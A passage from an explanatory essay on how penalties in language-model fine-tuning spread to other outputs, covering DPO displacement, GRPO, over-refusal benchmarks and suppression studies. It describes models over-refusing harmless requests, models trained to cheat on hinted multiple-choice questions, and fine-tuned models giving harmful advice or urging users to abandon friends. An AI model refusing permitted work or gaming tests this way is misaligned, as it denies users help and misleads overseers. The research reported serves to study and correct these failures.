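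A penalty on one output can affect others even in a model with two weights. Suppose the model has three possible outputs to a single prompt. A is harmful, while B and C are harmless. Each output has two features, with values (1,1) for A, (1,0) for B and (0,0) for C, so B shares one feature with A and C shares none. The model scores an output by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results (a dot product). The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

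With both weights at 0, every score is 0 and every output has a probability of one third. The gradient for A is its features minus the average features of all three outputs, or (1,1) − (2/3, 1/3) = (1/3, 2/3). A penalty with η = 1 therefore changes the weights to (−1/3, −2/3), and the scores become −1 for A, −1/3 for B and 0 for C. A second penalty works in the same way from the new weights:

| | A | B | C | B divided by C |
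|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| After one penalty | 0.176 | 0.344 | 0.480 | 0.72 |
| After two penalties | 0.065 | 0.287 | 0.648 | 0.44 |

The probability of the harmless output B holds steady at first and then falls, while that of the unrelated output C rises throughout. The probability that A loses is redistributed to B and C, but B's score also falls because B shares a feature with A. For B, the gain slightly outweighs the loss after one penalty but not after two. The last column shows that B was falling relative to C from the start. A developer who checked only B's probability after the first penalty would have missed this, just as an experimenter who checked only a rat's steady response rate on a safe lever could miss its fear.

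A step of η = 1 is far larger than those in real fine-tuning, so the formula is only a rough guide here. It predicts that B's log-probability will rise by 0.11 and then fall by 0.08, but it actually rises by 0.03 and then falls by 0.18.

Discrimination training works in this example too. If the developer follows the first penalty on A with an equal step that rewards B, B rises to 0.436 and A stays low at 0.188. The weight on the shared feature rises from −0.33 to 0.15, and the weight on the feature that only A has falls from −0.67 to −0.84. Rewarding the safe output shifts the suppression onto the feature that only the harmful output has, much as harmless trials do under the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

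### How a penalty can help the favourite output

Penalising one output can lower the probability of other outputs to the same prompt, even if they share nothing with it. Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. A later thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), explains that a penalty lowers the score of its target and raises the scores of the other outputs in proportion to their current probabilities, so the score of the most probable of them rises the most.

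Suppose three outputs with no features in common have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. If we penalise the least likely one with η = 1, the probabilities become 0.959, 0.038 and 0.003. The middle output has lost more than half its probability to the most likely one. The thesis shows that squeezing is worst when the penalised output was already unlikely. Rejected answers in DPO are often unlikely because they may come from an old dataset rather than from the model itself.

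In DPO, the reward for the preferred answer cancels the squeezing if both answers are a single token, but longer answers diverge. If one begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", only the updates at the first token share the same context, and the cancellation weakens after that. The thesis tested this with a small model that learned which of 16 tokens should follow another. Rewards alone flattened the model's probabilities, while rewards paired with penalties concentrated them on a few tokens.

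Squeezing operates among the outputs to one prompt, since each prompt's output probabilities add up to 1. It can still affect answers to other prompts through shared weights. According to the thesis, how far squeezing spreads depends on how severe it is, how similar the two cases are, and how probable the other answer was.

### When the preferred answer loses probability

DPO can make both answers in a pair less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained the small model OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer the answer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more probable. They suggest that the training step follows the difference between the two words, so much of what "No" and "Never" have in common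 cancels out, and what remains can favour a word with the opposite meaning.

Displacement can also be harmless. When the same researchers trained the larger Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

In one experiment, researchers used DPO only to train models to refuse unsafe requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. For over 70 per cent of the prompts, both the preferred and the rejected answer were refusals, so the training penalised the behaviour it was meant to encourage. The refusal rate rose when the researchers instead trained only on the 5 per cent of pairs whose answers differed most by a measure based on hidden embeddings, the lists of numbers the model uses to represent text.

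Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain displacement with the same inner product as before. Write g⁺ for the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability and g⁻ for that of the rejected one. After a small DPO step:

change in preferred answer ≈ c × (‖g⁺‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩)

change in rejected answer ≈ c × (⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁻‖²)

Here c is a positive number that depends on the learning rate and on how well the model already separates the pair, and ‖g‖² is the inner product of a gradient with itself. If ‖g⁺‖² is 4, ‖g⁻‖² is 9 and the inner product of the two gradients is 5, the log-probability of the preferred answer changes by −c and that of the rejected answer by −4c. The gap widens by 3c, which meets DPO's objective even though the preferred answer is now less likely. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected gradient was often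 the larger of the two, which makes this outcome more common.

Pairs of similar answers should be the most vulnerable, because a large overlap makes the inner product large. But we can't always judge similarity by reading the answers. Razin and colleagues found that the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement, while their measure of hidden embeddings did. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers still measure similarity in different ways. It also cites evidence that DPO tends to harm maths and reasoning. Few answers to a maths problem are correct, so probability that leaves a correct one has few other correct answers to move to.

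### Gating and normalization

Newer work has measured how far the losses spread and found ways to reduce them. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained a small model, Pythia-410M, on a standard preference dataset. DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred answers by 11.90 and that of rejected answers by 26.35. The log-probability of unrelated answers fell by 27.55, slightly more than that of the rejected answers, which the training had penalised. Some of the fall in unrelated answers may be harmless, since they are often answers nobody would want, but the fall in preferred answers is harder to dismiss.

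The proposed remedy is a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the rejected answer's part of the loss. It stays near 1 while the rejected answer is reasonably probable and drops towards 0 once it is unlikely, when a further penalty would do little except cause squeezing. With two versions of the gate, preferred answers rose by 1.17 and 1.30, and unrelated ones fell by only 1.42 and 3.86. But the gap between preferred and rejected answers grew less, by 8.48 and 8.90 compared with 14.45 under ordinary DPO. Judges still preferred the gated models' answers in all 32 comparisons, though each comparison used only 30 prompts and some margins were narrow.

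Displacement varies by model and dataset, and sometimes does not occur. On the same data, ordinary DPO lowered preferred answers by 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, but by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B, a model of about the same size. On a different dataset, LLaMA-7B's preferred answers rose.

In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to DPO comparing two answers without constraining their combined probability. If both answers become less likely, others must become more likely, including some that never appeared in the training data. The researchers added a loss term that keeps the pair's combined probability, adjusted for length, close to its original value. This raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's scores for answer quality by over 20 per cent in relative terms, and its scores on general tests by over 9 per cent.

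Im and colleagues also found that a few tokens account for much of the displacement. After DPO, the log-probability of most tokens in their model had changed by less than 2.5, but that of the worst-affected token in an answer had typically fallen by about 10. A large fall in an answer's log-probability can therefore come from one or two tokens, which helps explain why DPO often improves a model's writing even as the preferred answers become less probable. Mouiche and Bahi's totals may overstate the damage for the same reason, although they come from different models.

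Other papers propose different causes. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that penalties produce errors that grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) argues that the form of DPO's loss makes it more prone to displacement than some alternatives. These explanations can all be true, since curvature, similarity and the form of the loss each affect how a training step changes the model.

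In *SLIME*, Afanasyev and Iov (2026) argue that rejected answers are often fluent and partly correct. Penalising every token in them therefore suppresses good grammar and reasoning along with the fault. Their method rewards the preferred answer separately and discourages the model from assigning extremely low probabilities to the tokens of rejected answers.

### Penalties for correct steps

Reinforcement learning with GRPO has the same difficulty, because every token in an answer usually gets the same advantage. If a model gets nine steps of a calculation right and the tenth wrong, all ten receive the penalty. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested the consequences on small models by updating them on one maths question at a time and restoring the original weights after each update. The correct answers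 to some questions gained very little probability or lost some. Most of these gained much more without the penalties. The smallest gains were on questions where the wrong answers were nearly right, or were right but in the wrong format.

Removing all the penalties lowered average performance by 1.3 per cent in one of the models. Weakening the penalty only on the tokens that did the most harm to correct answers worked better. Wang and colleagues also found that DPO produced worse answers when they removed its penalties early in training. Collateral suppression is therefore a side effect of useful penalties.

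The problem can build up over a long training run. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied models that search for documents before answering questions. By step 140 of training, about 60 per cent of failed attempts began with a search that found the same documents as a successful attempt. Training penalised those searches because the attempts later failed. Their probability fell faster and faster, and eventually the models wrote nonsense where the search should have been. A correction that acted only when an action's probability was falling, and only on the tokens responsible, kept training stable.

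### How far the comparison with conditioning goes

Shared features in fine-tuning act much like shared cues in conditioning. The pigeons shocked for pecking at a green key also pecked less at similar colours, and a penalty on one output also lowers others whose gradients overlap with its own. Safe examples can narrow the spread in both cases, but the timing can differ. The pigeons' suppression began broad and narrowed because they kept encountering safe colours, whereas output B had no safe examples to protect it and did worse after the second penalty than after the first.

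Contingency has a looser counterpart in fine-tuning. A correct search in a failed attempt is like the harmless things a resident does between hitting himself and receiving a delayed shock. But a rat has to learn which act brings the shock, while the training program applies the penalty directly to the output that received it. Random punishment also has a different effect. It frightened Estes's rats into pressing less, but if a faulty program gave rewards at random in the simplest form of GRPO, training would be as likely to raise an answer's probability as to lower it, and the changes would cancel out on average.

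Punishment contrast also has a partial counterpart in fine-tuning. A rat that stops pressing one lever has more time to press the other, and similarly, a model that gives one output less probability must give others more. A frightened rat can stop working for food altogether, but a model's outputs to a prompt cannot all become less probable. The nearest equivalent to the rat's stopping would be a model that gave the same safe, uninformative answer to almost everything.

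Fear has no established counterpart in fine-tuning. In Estes's theory, fear weakens all reward-seeking at once, but nothing in the gradient formula does this. A penalty changes weights, and it affects other outputs through those weights or because probabilities must add up to 1. If a model becomes unhelpful in general, its developer can't infer that it has learned something like fear, because overlapping features and squeezing could produce the same result.

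Many of Estes's rats started pressing again once the shocks stopped. But a model's weights don't change after fine-tuning ends, so anything a penalty has suppressed stays suppressed until someone trains the model again.

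## Refusal training and harmless requests

Collateral suppression in language models is easiest to observe after refusal training, which closely resembles a penalty because it rewards refusing. The suppression appears as over-refusal, in which the model also refuses harmless requests. For example, a model trained not to help people kill each other may also refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program.

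### How researchers measure over-refusal

Researchers usually test for excessive refusal by giving a model harmless requests that sound harmful and counting the refusals. XSTest, the first test designed for this purpose, has 250 such requests in ten categories, and the later OR-Bench has 80,000 (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, *RefusalBench*, 2026). XSTest also includes similar requests that are unsafe, so a model cannot do well just by answering everything.

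The quickest way to count refusals is to search the replies for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". A slower way is to have another language model judge each reply. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on 7,664 requests, some of them harmful. GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered anyway, so its refusal rate was 32.8 per cent by phrase search but 20.9 per cent according to two judges. Claude Opus 5 tended to refuse conversationally, and its rate was 7.0 per cent by phrase search but 11.5 per cent according to the judges.

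In August 2026 Jordan ran six models on several sets of harmless requests, including FalseReject, which dates from 2025. The table gives the percentage of requests that both judges agreed the model had refused:

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
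| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

XSTest is now too easy to distinguish between these models. The other two sets still can, but they consist of requests chosen because models find them hard, so 15 per cent is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use. For Opus 5, a separate filter also stopped 13.0 per cent of the FalseReject requests before the model could finish a reply. Users experience a blocked request as a refusal, but it is not evidence about how the model was trained. Developers can retrain a filter separately from the model, and according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company has done so with a more detailed account of which biology requests are harmless.

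Developers' own tests give much lower figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model than those in the table, reports no refusals on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, with the filters off and no standing instructions. Opus 5 refused 0.09 per cent of the same requests, compared with 15.7 per cent of FalseReject, so the refusal rate depends far more on the choice of requests than on which recent model is tested. Fable 5.1 handled 94.7 per cent of harmful requests safely, slightly less than Opus 5's 96.3 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports fewer needless refusals than in earlier models.

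Specialists, however, can find that models refuse many harmless requests. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models requests about protein design that differed only in the protein involved. On the test's leaderboard, published by Applied Scientific Intelligence, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77 per cent of the requests about ordinary human proteins and GPT-5.5 refused 58 per cent. DeepSeek R1 refused none of them, but it also refused only about 14 per cent of the requests it should have refused. Nearly all refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which suggests that they came more from a standard safety mechanism than from the model's reasoning about each request.

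### What models refuse after the harm is removed

None of these tests shows how refusals spread during training, because outsiders don't know what the leading models were trained on. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) did the refusal training themselves. Their main model was a version of Meta's Llama 3 that someone had altered to answer almost anything, so it rarely refused before this training.

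Researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remove the harmful part of the harmful requests used in training and keep the rest. For example, a request about how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office became a question about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally. GPT-4o then reworded each result three times, first keeping all the content, then dropping up to one detail, and finally dropping any number of details. The last version of the example left out the filing cabinet and was about safely obtaining documents from an office.

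The researchers trained the model in two ways. One used only harmful requests and refusals. The other also included harmless requests with helpful answers, and gave the refusals a weight of 0.2 and the helpful answers 0.8. These are the percentages of harmless requests that the model refused:

| Request | Before training | Refusals only | Refusals and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless remnant | 3.6 | 100.0 | 71.4 |
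| Reworded, same content | 3.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 |
| Up to one detail dropped | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Details dropped freely | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

The last column is a generalization gradient, in which the training request corresponds to Honig and Slivka's green light. Rewording the request alone made almost no difference, so the model was responding to more than the exact words. Refusals fell substantially only when the content changed. The gradient is shallow, since the model still refused even the least similar version 45.4 per cent of the time.

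When the training contains only refusals, the slope is almost flat, as it was for Honig's pigeons without a safe key. The comparison is imperfect because no slope can appear if a model already refuses everything. In a second experiment with Llama 2, the new training included no harmless examples, yet refusals fell from 94.7 to 61.9 per cent across the four versions. Some of that slope existed before the new training, when Llama 2 refused 22.2 per cent of the remnants and 3.2 per cent of the vaguest rewordings.

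The rewordings also became vaguer as they became less similar, and vagueness alone might make a model more likely to answer. Xue and colleagues also took a separate measurement that avoids this problem. They gave the trained Llama 2 ordinary chat requests and compared its internal representations of them with those of the remnants. On average, the requests it refused were closer to the remnants than the ones it answered were.

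### Why 248 examples did more than 22,000

The remedy follows from the same idea. Xue and colleagues used the remnants to make 248 harmless training examples with helpful answers, and compared them with about 22,000 generic ones from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. Adding the 248 matched examples amounts to discrimination training. The percentages are for the altered Llama 3:

| | Before training | Generic examples | Matched examples |
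|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: ordinary chat requests | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| Refused: school mathematics | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Refused: database tasks | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| Refused: OR-Bench-Hard | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Answered: harmful requests | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The matched examples did far better with about a ninetieth of the data, but they did not undo all the damage. In this model, refusals stayed above their starting level on every harmless test, although the paper claims they fell below it. The model still refused most of the look-alikes in OR-Bench-Hard.

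But the model also answered more harmful requests, 8.0 per cent instead of 1.4. On two other sets, the rate rose from zero to 3.0 and 2.1 per cent. These rates are all far below the 80 per cent or more before training, but a developer worried about rare and serious misuse might not accept the increase.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule can explain the advantage. In a harmful request about a filing cabinet, the cabinet is a harmless cue that gains strength from being paired with the harmful one. A harmless question about a filing cabinet can weaken the link between filing cabinets and refusing, but a recipe from the generic collection can't, because it contains neither cue. When Xue and colleagues made the harmless examples from the less similar rewordings, refusals of chat requests rose from 21.1 per cent to 54.6 and 60.3 per cent. The model also answered fewer harmful requests, at 3.5 and 4.2 per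 cent.

Similarity explains the mathematics result less easily. A school mathematics problem has little in common with a burglary, yet after training with generic examples the model refused mathematics more often than ordinary chat. Qwen2.5, trained in the same way, refused 30.4 per cent of the mathematics problems. Refusal had evidently become close to a default response, and the matched examples ended this tendency even though they were not about mathematics.

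The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which is closer to a real penalty. With generic examples, the model refused no mathematics and only 6.7 per cent of chat requests, but 98.5 per cent of OR-Bench-Hard. Refusals spread to a much narrower range of harmless requests than with supervised training, perhaps because reinforcement learning also discourages large changes from the model's original behaviour. Matched examples cut refusals on OR-Bench-Hard to 57.1 per cent, but the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 8.2 to 25.3 per cent, a larger increase than with supervised training.

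All these figures come from keyword searches, a limit that Xue and colleagues acknowledge. An apology followed by a correct solution would count as a refusal, while a useless reply with no stock phrase would count as an answer. Such errors can hardly explain a gap between 1.0 and 95.8 per cent. They matter more for harmful requests, because the search counts a request as answered whenever no refusal phrase appears, even if the reply contains nothing dangerous. The figures could therefore overstate how many harmful requests received dangerous replies.

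### The effect of a stock phrase

Training on refusals teaches a model how to refuse as well as when. Most refusals in training data open with a formula such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then give reasons. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, varied this format while using the same 256 harmful requests. They used models that had not been trained to follow instructions, so earlier refusal training would not interfere. They also added 1,024 ordinary instructions with answers to the training data. A judge model scored the replies, and people who checked a sample largely agreed with its scores.

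For Llama-3.1-8B, the results on XSTest's harmless look-alikes and two sets of harmful requests were:

| Response used in training | Harmless answered (%) | Harmful answered, two tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then reasons | 39 | 2 and 2 |
| Stock phrase only | 48 | 3 and 2 |
| Reasons, then stock phrase | 60 | 2 and 4 |
| Reasons only | 71 | 2 and 6 |
| Reasons that name the request | 80 | 4 and 5 |

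Naming the request means saying, for example, that counterfeiting money is illegal, not that "this kind of behavior" is. A model trained on such reasons has to write different words for different requests and state what makes each one harmful, instead of repeating a stock phrase. Because a model writes from left to right, a stock phrase at the start also commits it to refusing before it gives any reasons, which probably explains why adding reasons after the phrase did not help.

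The effect also occurred without an apology. When Kim and Kim opened the reasons with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered only 44 per cent of the look-alikes. With 15 different refusal phrases instead of one, it answered 55 per cent. The main problem therefore seems to be that the same opening follows every harmful request, so any feature those requests share can come to trigger that opening.

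Safety changed slightly. In Mistral-7B, the second model reported in detail, training on reasons that named the request raised the share of harmless requests answered from 49 to 83 per cent. The share of harmful requests answered also rose, from 1 per cent or less to between 6 and 8 per cent. On four collections of harder attacks, models trained only on reasons were about as safe as those trained with the phrase.

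Kim and Kim then tied the phrase to single words. They chose *drug*, *kill*, *money*, *steal* and *shoot*, and trained five versions of the model on the same harmful requests. In each version, only the roughly 51 responses to requests with one of these words began with the phrase, and the others gave reasons only. They then tested each version on 50 harmless requests per word:

| Word in the harmless request | Answered: no phrase in training (%) | Answered: phrase tied to this word (%) | Answered: phrase tied to another word (%) |
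|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80 | 70 | 80–86 |
| Kill | 82 | 76 | 80–86 |
| Money | 60 | 36 | 42 |
| Steal | 64 | 52 | 64–70 |
| Shoot | 88 | 72 | 88–90 |

This is close to the two-lever experiment, with five words in place of the two levers. For four of the words, the model answered fewer harmless requests only when the phrase was tied to that word. But it answered fewer harmless requests about money whichever word had the phrase. The effects are small in absolute terms. With 50 requests per word, the model answered three fewer for *kill*.

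### Which view of spread fits best

The intermediate view explains most of this, and the inner products that predict the effects of a penalty show how it can work. Let r be a refusal, x a harmful training request and x′ a harmless one with a helpful answer h. After one small step that rewards refusing x, the model's preference for refusing x′ over answering it changes by about:

η(⟨∇log π(r|x′), ∇log π(r|x)⟩ − ⟨∇log π(h|x′), ∇log π(r|x)⟩)

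If the first inner product is 5 and the second is 1, the preference for refusing grows by 4η, even though the training step did not include x′. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measured such overlaps in Llama 2. The gradients from harmful requests overlapped more with the gradient for refusing a harmless look-alike than with the gradient for answering it. They overlapped little with the gradients from clearly harmless requests.

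The gradients from refusals also resembled one another, so their effects accumulated, while the gradients from ordinary requests pointed in many directions. This may be why 22,000 generic examples could not outweigh a much smaller set of refusals. Chen and colleagues reduced over-refusal by removing the main refusal directions from the updates for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and by training the model to represent the two kinds of request differently.

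The view that only the target is suppressed fits the evidence poorly, because even the best remedies left many harmless requests unanswered when they resembled harmful ones. The model that refused nearly all school mathematics fits the general view better, although Estes attributed broad suppression to fear, and this model was giving the response that its training had rewarded. The sceptical view, that treatment conditioned very little, does not fit a model whose refusals of harmless remnants rose from 3.6 to 71.4 per cent.

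Studies disagree on whether models that answer fewer harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones, as they would if safety required broad suppression. The OR-Bench paper reports this pattern across 32 models, but *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 openly available models. On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8 per cent of harmless requests and gave harmful answers to 0.2 per cent of toxic ones, while the rates for Airavata-7B were 40.7 and 11.7 per cent. These models differ in much besides their refusal training, so the comparison can't show what caused the difference.

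A model can refuse a harmless prompt because of particular words in it. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3 per cent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its overall rate on the same test. When the writer of one prompt said they were proud to be Jewish, the closely related Llama-3-8B declined to respond in case its reply seemed discriminatory.

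## Penalised conduct and suppressed knowledge in language models

Refusal training mostly rewards one kind of response, so over-refusal is weak evidence about what a penalty does by itself. In several recent experiments, researchers instead penalised particular outputs or a whole field of knowledge, then measured what else the model lost. The loss of harmless behaviour ranged from almost nothing to nearly everything the model could do in the penalised situation.

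### Penalising a habit of cheating

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first taught two models to cheat on a multiple-choice test. Most of the training questions included a planted hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believed it was correct. The sample responses began with sensible reasoning about the question, mentioned the hint partway through, and ended with the hinted answer.

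The researchers then tried four ways to remove the habit. Gradient ascent made 500 of the cheating responses less probable, while ordinary training maintained the model's normal answers to questions without hints. The second method used no penalty and trained the model on 1,000 hinted questions with sound reasoning and right answers. The third was GRPO, with a reward of 1 for the right answer and −1 for the planted one. The fourth was their own method, PEARL, a version of GRPO in which some attempts start partway through a cheating response, so that the model is also trained to recover from one.

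They tested the models on 200 new questions, each with and without a hint. The cheating rate is the share of questions a model got right without the hint but answered with the planted option when the hint was there. All figures are percentages:

| | Qwen3-4B: cheating | Right, hint | Right, no hint | GPT-OSS-20B: cheating | Right, hint | Right, no hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.8 | 42.9 | 53.8 | 26.1 | 43.0 | 57.5 |
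| After learning to cheat | 71.9 | 9.7 | 46.8 | 70.3 | 14.0 | 45.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.7 | 39.5 | 44.7 | 31.8 | 56.8 |
| Good answers only | 3.9 | 45.6 | 47.4 | 5.9 | 51.1 | 57.2 |
| GRPO | 74.8 | 1.3 | 25.1 | 6.6 | 50.8 | 56.1 |
| PEARL | 1.6 | 48.1 | 49.7 | 2.0 | 55.4 | 58.7 |

On Qwen3-4B, gradient ascent gave the lowest cheating rate in the table, but the model answered only 0.7 per cent of hinted questions correctly. A developer who recorded only the cheating rate would have called gradient ascent the best treatment. Random guessing would have got 10 to 25 per cent right, because the questions had between four and ten options. The model must therefore have mostly stopped giving usable answers, or avoided the right option as well as the planted one. The first is more likely, since He and colleagues note that gradient ascent made responses incoherent.

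Most of the damage was on hinted questions. Without a hint, the small model still got 39.5 per cent right, down from 46.8. This resembles the conditioned suppression of Estes and Skinner's rats, but we can explain it without anything like fear. The gradient-ascent training penalised every response to a hinted question and rewarded every response to an unhinted one, so the model had no example of an acceptable answer to a hinted question.

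The penalised responses were also mostly good reasoning. Only the final answer and a few sentences about the hint were faulty, but the penalty applied to the whole response, just as GRPO penalises nine correct steps of a calculation along with an incorrect tenth step. Training on good answers required a much smaller change, since the model could keep its reasoning and stop following the hint.

Gradient ascent changed the larger model much less. Cheating fell only to 44.7 per cent, and right answers to hinted questions rose to 31.8 per cent. Accuracy without hints almost returned to its original level, probably because the training included good answers to such questions. The paper lists one set of training settings for gradient ascent, so the larger model may have needed bigger steps or more of them, and its accuracy on hinted questions might then have collapsed too. The same procedure can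 evidently suppress too much in one model and too little in another, but results from two models aren't enough to establish that larger ones are safer to penalise.

GRPO on the small model had the worst outcome, since the model lost nearly half its accuracy on unhinted questions and kept cheating. He and colleagues attribute this to a lack of contrast. If all four attempts at a question choose the planted option, they all earn −1, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing. The reward of −0.2 for answers that were neither right nor planted may have made things worse. If three attempts cheat and the fourth gives one of these other wrong answers, the average reward is −0.8, the standard deviation is 0.35, and the fourth attempt has an advantage of about 1.73. Training then makes that wrong answer more probable, exactly as it would if the answer were right.

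A short round of training on good answers before GRPO prevented the collapse, cutting cheating to 1.3 per cent and raising accuracy on hinted questions to 41.6 per cent. PEARL, which ignores answers that are neither right nor planted, kept more accuracy without that first round. It also used up to three times as many attempts per question as GRPO, which may explain some of its advantage. Both methods contain penalties, so penalties alone did not ruin the small model's answers. Gradient ascent lacked a reward for answering hinted questions correctly.

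Further training could restore the lost ability. When the researchers trained the collapsed GRPO model on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to hints, its accuracy rose from 25.1 to 50.8 per cent without hints and from 1.3 to 49.6 per cent with them, and cheating fell to 5.2 per cent. Further training could also bring cheating back: after 2,000 further examples of cheating, the larger model that had learned from good answers cheated 35.5 per cent of the time, and the one trained with PEARL 21.8 per cent.

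### Penalising one behaviour and measuring another

Developers sometimes want a penalty to spread beyond the conduct it targets. Models fine-tuned to write computer code with hidden security flaws can start giving harmful advice about ordinary matters, such as suggesting expired medicines to someone who is bored. He et al. produced this effect in GPT-OSS-20B, and a judge model rated 29.5 per cent of the fine-tuned model's replies to eight everyday prompts as misaligned.

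Gradient ascent on the flawed code reduced that figure to 4.3 per cent, although no conversations were penalised. Training on 500 careful answers to sensitive questions, with no penalty, reduced it to 3.8 per cent. The gradient-ascent runs also included good examples to retain, so the penalty may not explain the whole reduction. Still, suppression seems to have spread well beyond the penalised text, in this case to unwanted behaviour.

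The alternative, penalising the harmful replies themselves, failed. The rate afterwards was 32.1 per cent, and the average rating of the replies fell from 66 to 52 out of 100. Squeezing may be the reason, since if many of the likely replies to a prompt are bad, a penalty on one of them can shift probability to the others.

The link between flawed code and bad advice was unplanned, but Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created links deliberately in *Behavioral Couplings*. They trained models on invented documents about fictional characters, each with two distinct behaviours. One character, Ducky, explains science like a cheerful rubber duck and also urges people to give up their human friends. The documents alone had little effect on the models' behaviour. But when the researchers then trained a model only to explain science like a rubber duck, it also began urging users to give up their friends.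 Across three characters and two models, the untrained behaviour appeared in 23 to 93 per cent of replies to suitable prompts.

Explaining science playfully and discouraging friendship have little in common, so the link between them came from association. Suppression had also spread by association in Holland's rats, which lost their appetite for food pellets after a tone they associated with the pellets was followed by illness. To test the effect of a penalty, Hahm and colleagues used a Qwen3.5-9B model that had already learned from the documents. They penalised one behaviour of each pair, using a form of gradient ascent that weakens as the text becomes unlikely, and then trained the model on the other behaviour. The trained behaviour appeared in 98 to 100 per cent of replies, and the penalised one in none.

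The penalty apparently affected only the behaviour it targeted, though the order of training weakens this evidence. The model was showing neither behaviour when it was penalised, and it learned the partner behaviour afterwards from 1,000 examples. The experiment therefore shows that the partner behaviour was still easy to teach after the penalty, but not that it would have survived if the model had already been using it. The 1,000 examples might also have overcome a fair amount of suppression, which the results would not reveal.

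Ducky is a poor test for another reason. Training the model to discourage friendships never produced the duck voice, so penalising that behaviour had no obvious way to affect the voice. The other two characters are better evidence. One loves owls and acacia trees, and the other is fascinated by quantum physics and wants to conquer humanity. In separate runs without a penalty, training on the love of acacias or the wish for conquest brought out the same character's other trait in at least 97 per cent of replies. Penalising the love of acacias or the wish for conquest still did not stop the model from learning the other trait. A stronger experiment would establish both behaviours first, then penalise one and measure how often the other appears. It would also measure the effect on similar but harmless replies, such as advice to leave a friend who is violent.

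### Suppressing medicine and damaging biology

Developers may also want a model to lack dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological weapons. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. They suppressed it during pretraining, the first stage of training on a huge amount of text, rather than fine-tuning, but each penalty was an ordinary gradient-ascent step. They removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up a fifth of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the rest, they took one penalty step that made some of the removed documents less probable.

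Biology was the closest subject that they wanted the model to keep. A model that never reads medical documents will know less biology even without a penalty, so a fair measure has to subtract the effect of removing them. The researchers measured loss, the negative log-probability of the right answer to a test question, averaged over its tokens. A higher loss means that the model knows less. Subtracting the loss of models that had only the removal leaves the loss that the penalties added:

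| Weights in the model | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Biology divided by medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 2.55 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 224 million | 2.95 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 521 million | 3.42 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 1,030 million | 2.82 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

In the largest model, the penalties lowered the probability of each token in a correct medical answer by about 94 per cent on average, and of each token in a correct biology answer by about 14 per cent. In the two larger models, removing the documents raised the loss on biology by 0.40 and 0.44, more than the penalties did. If this increase were not subtracted, it would be wrongly attributed to the penalties.

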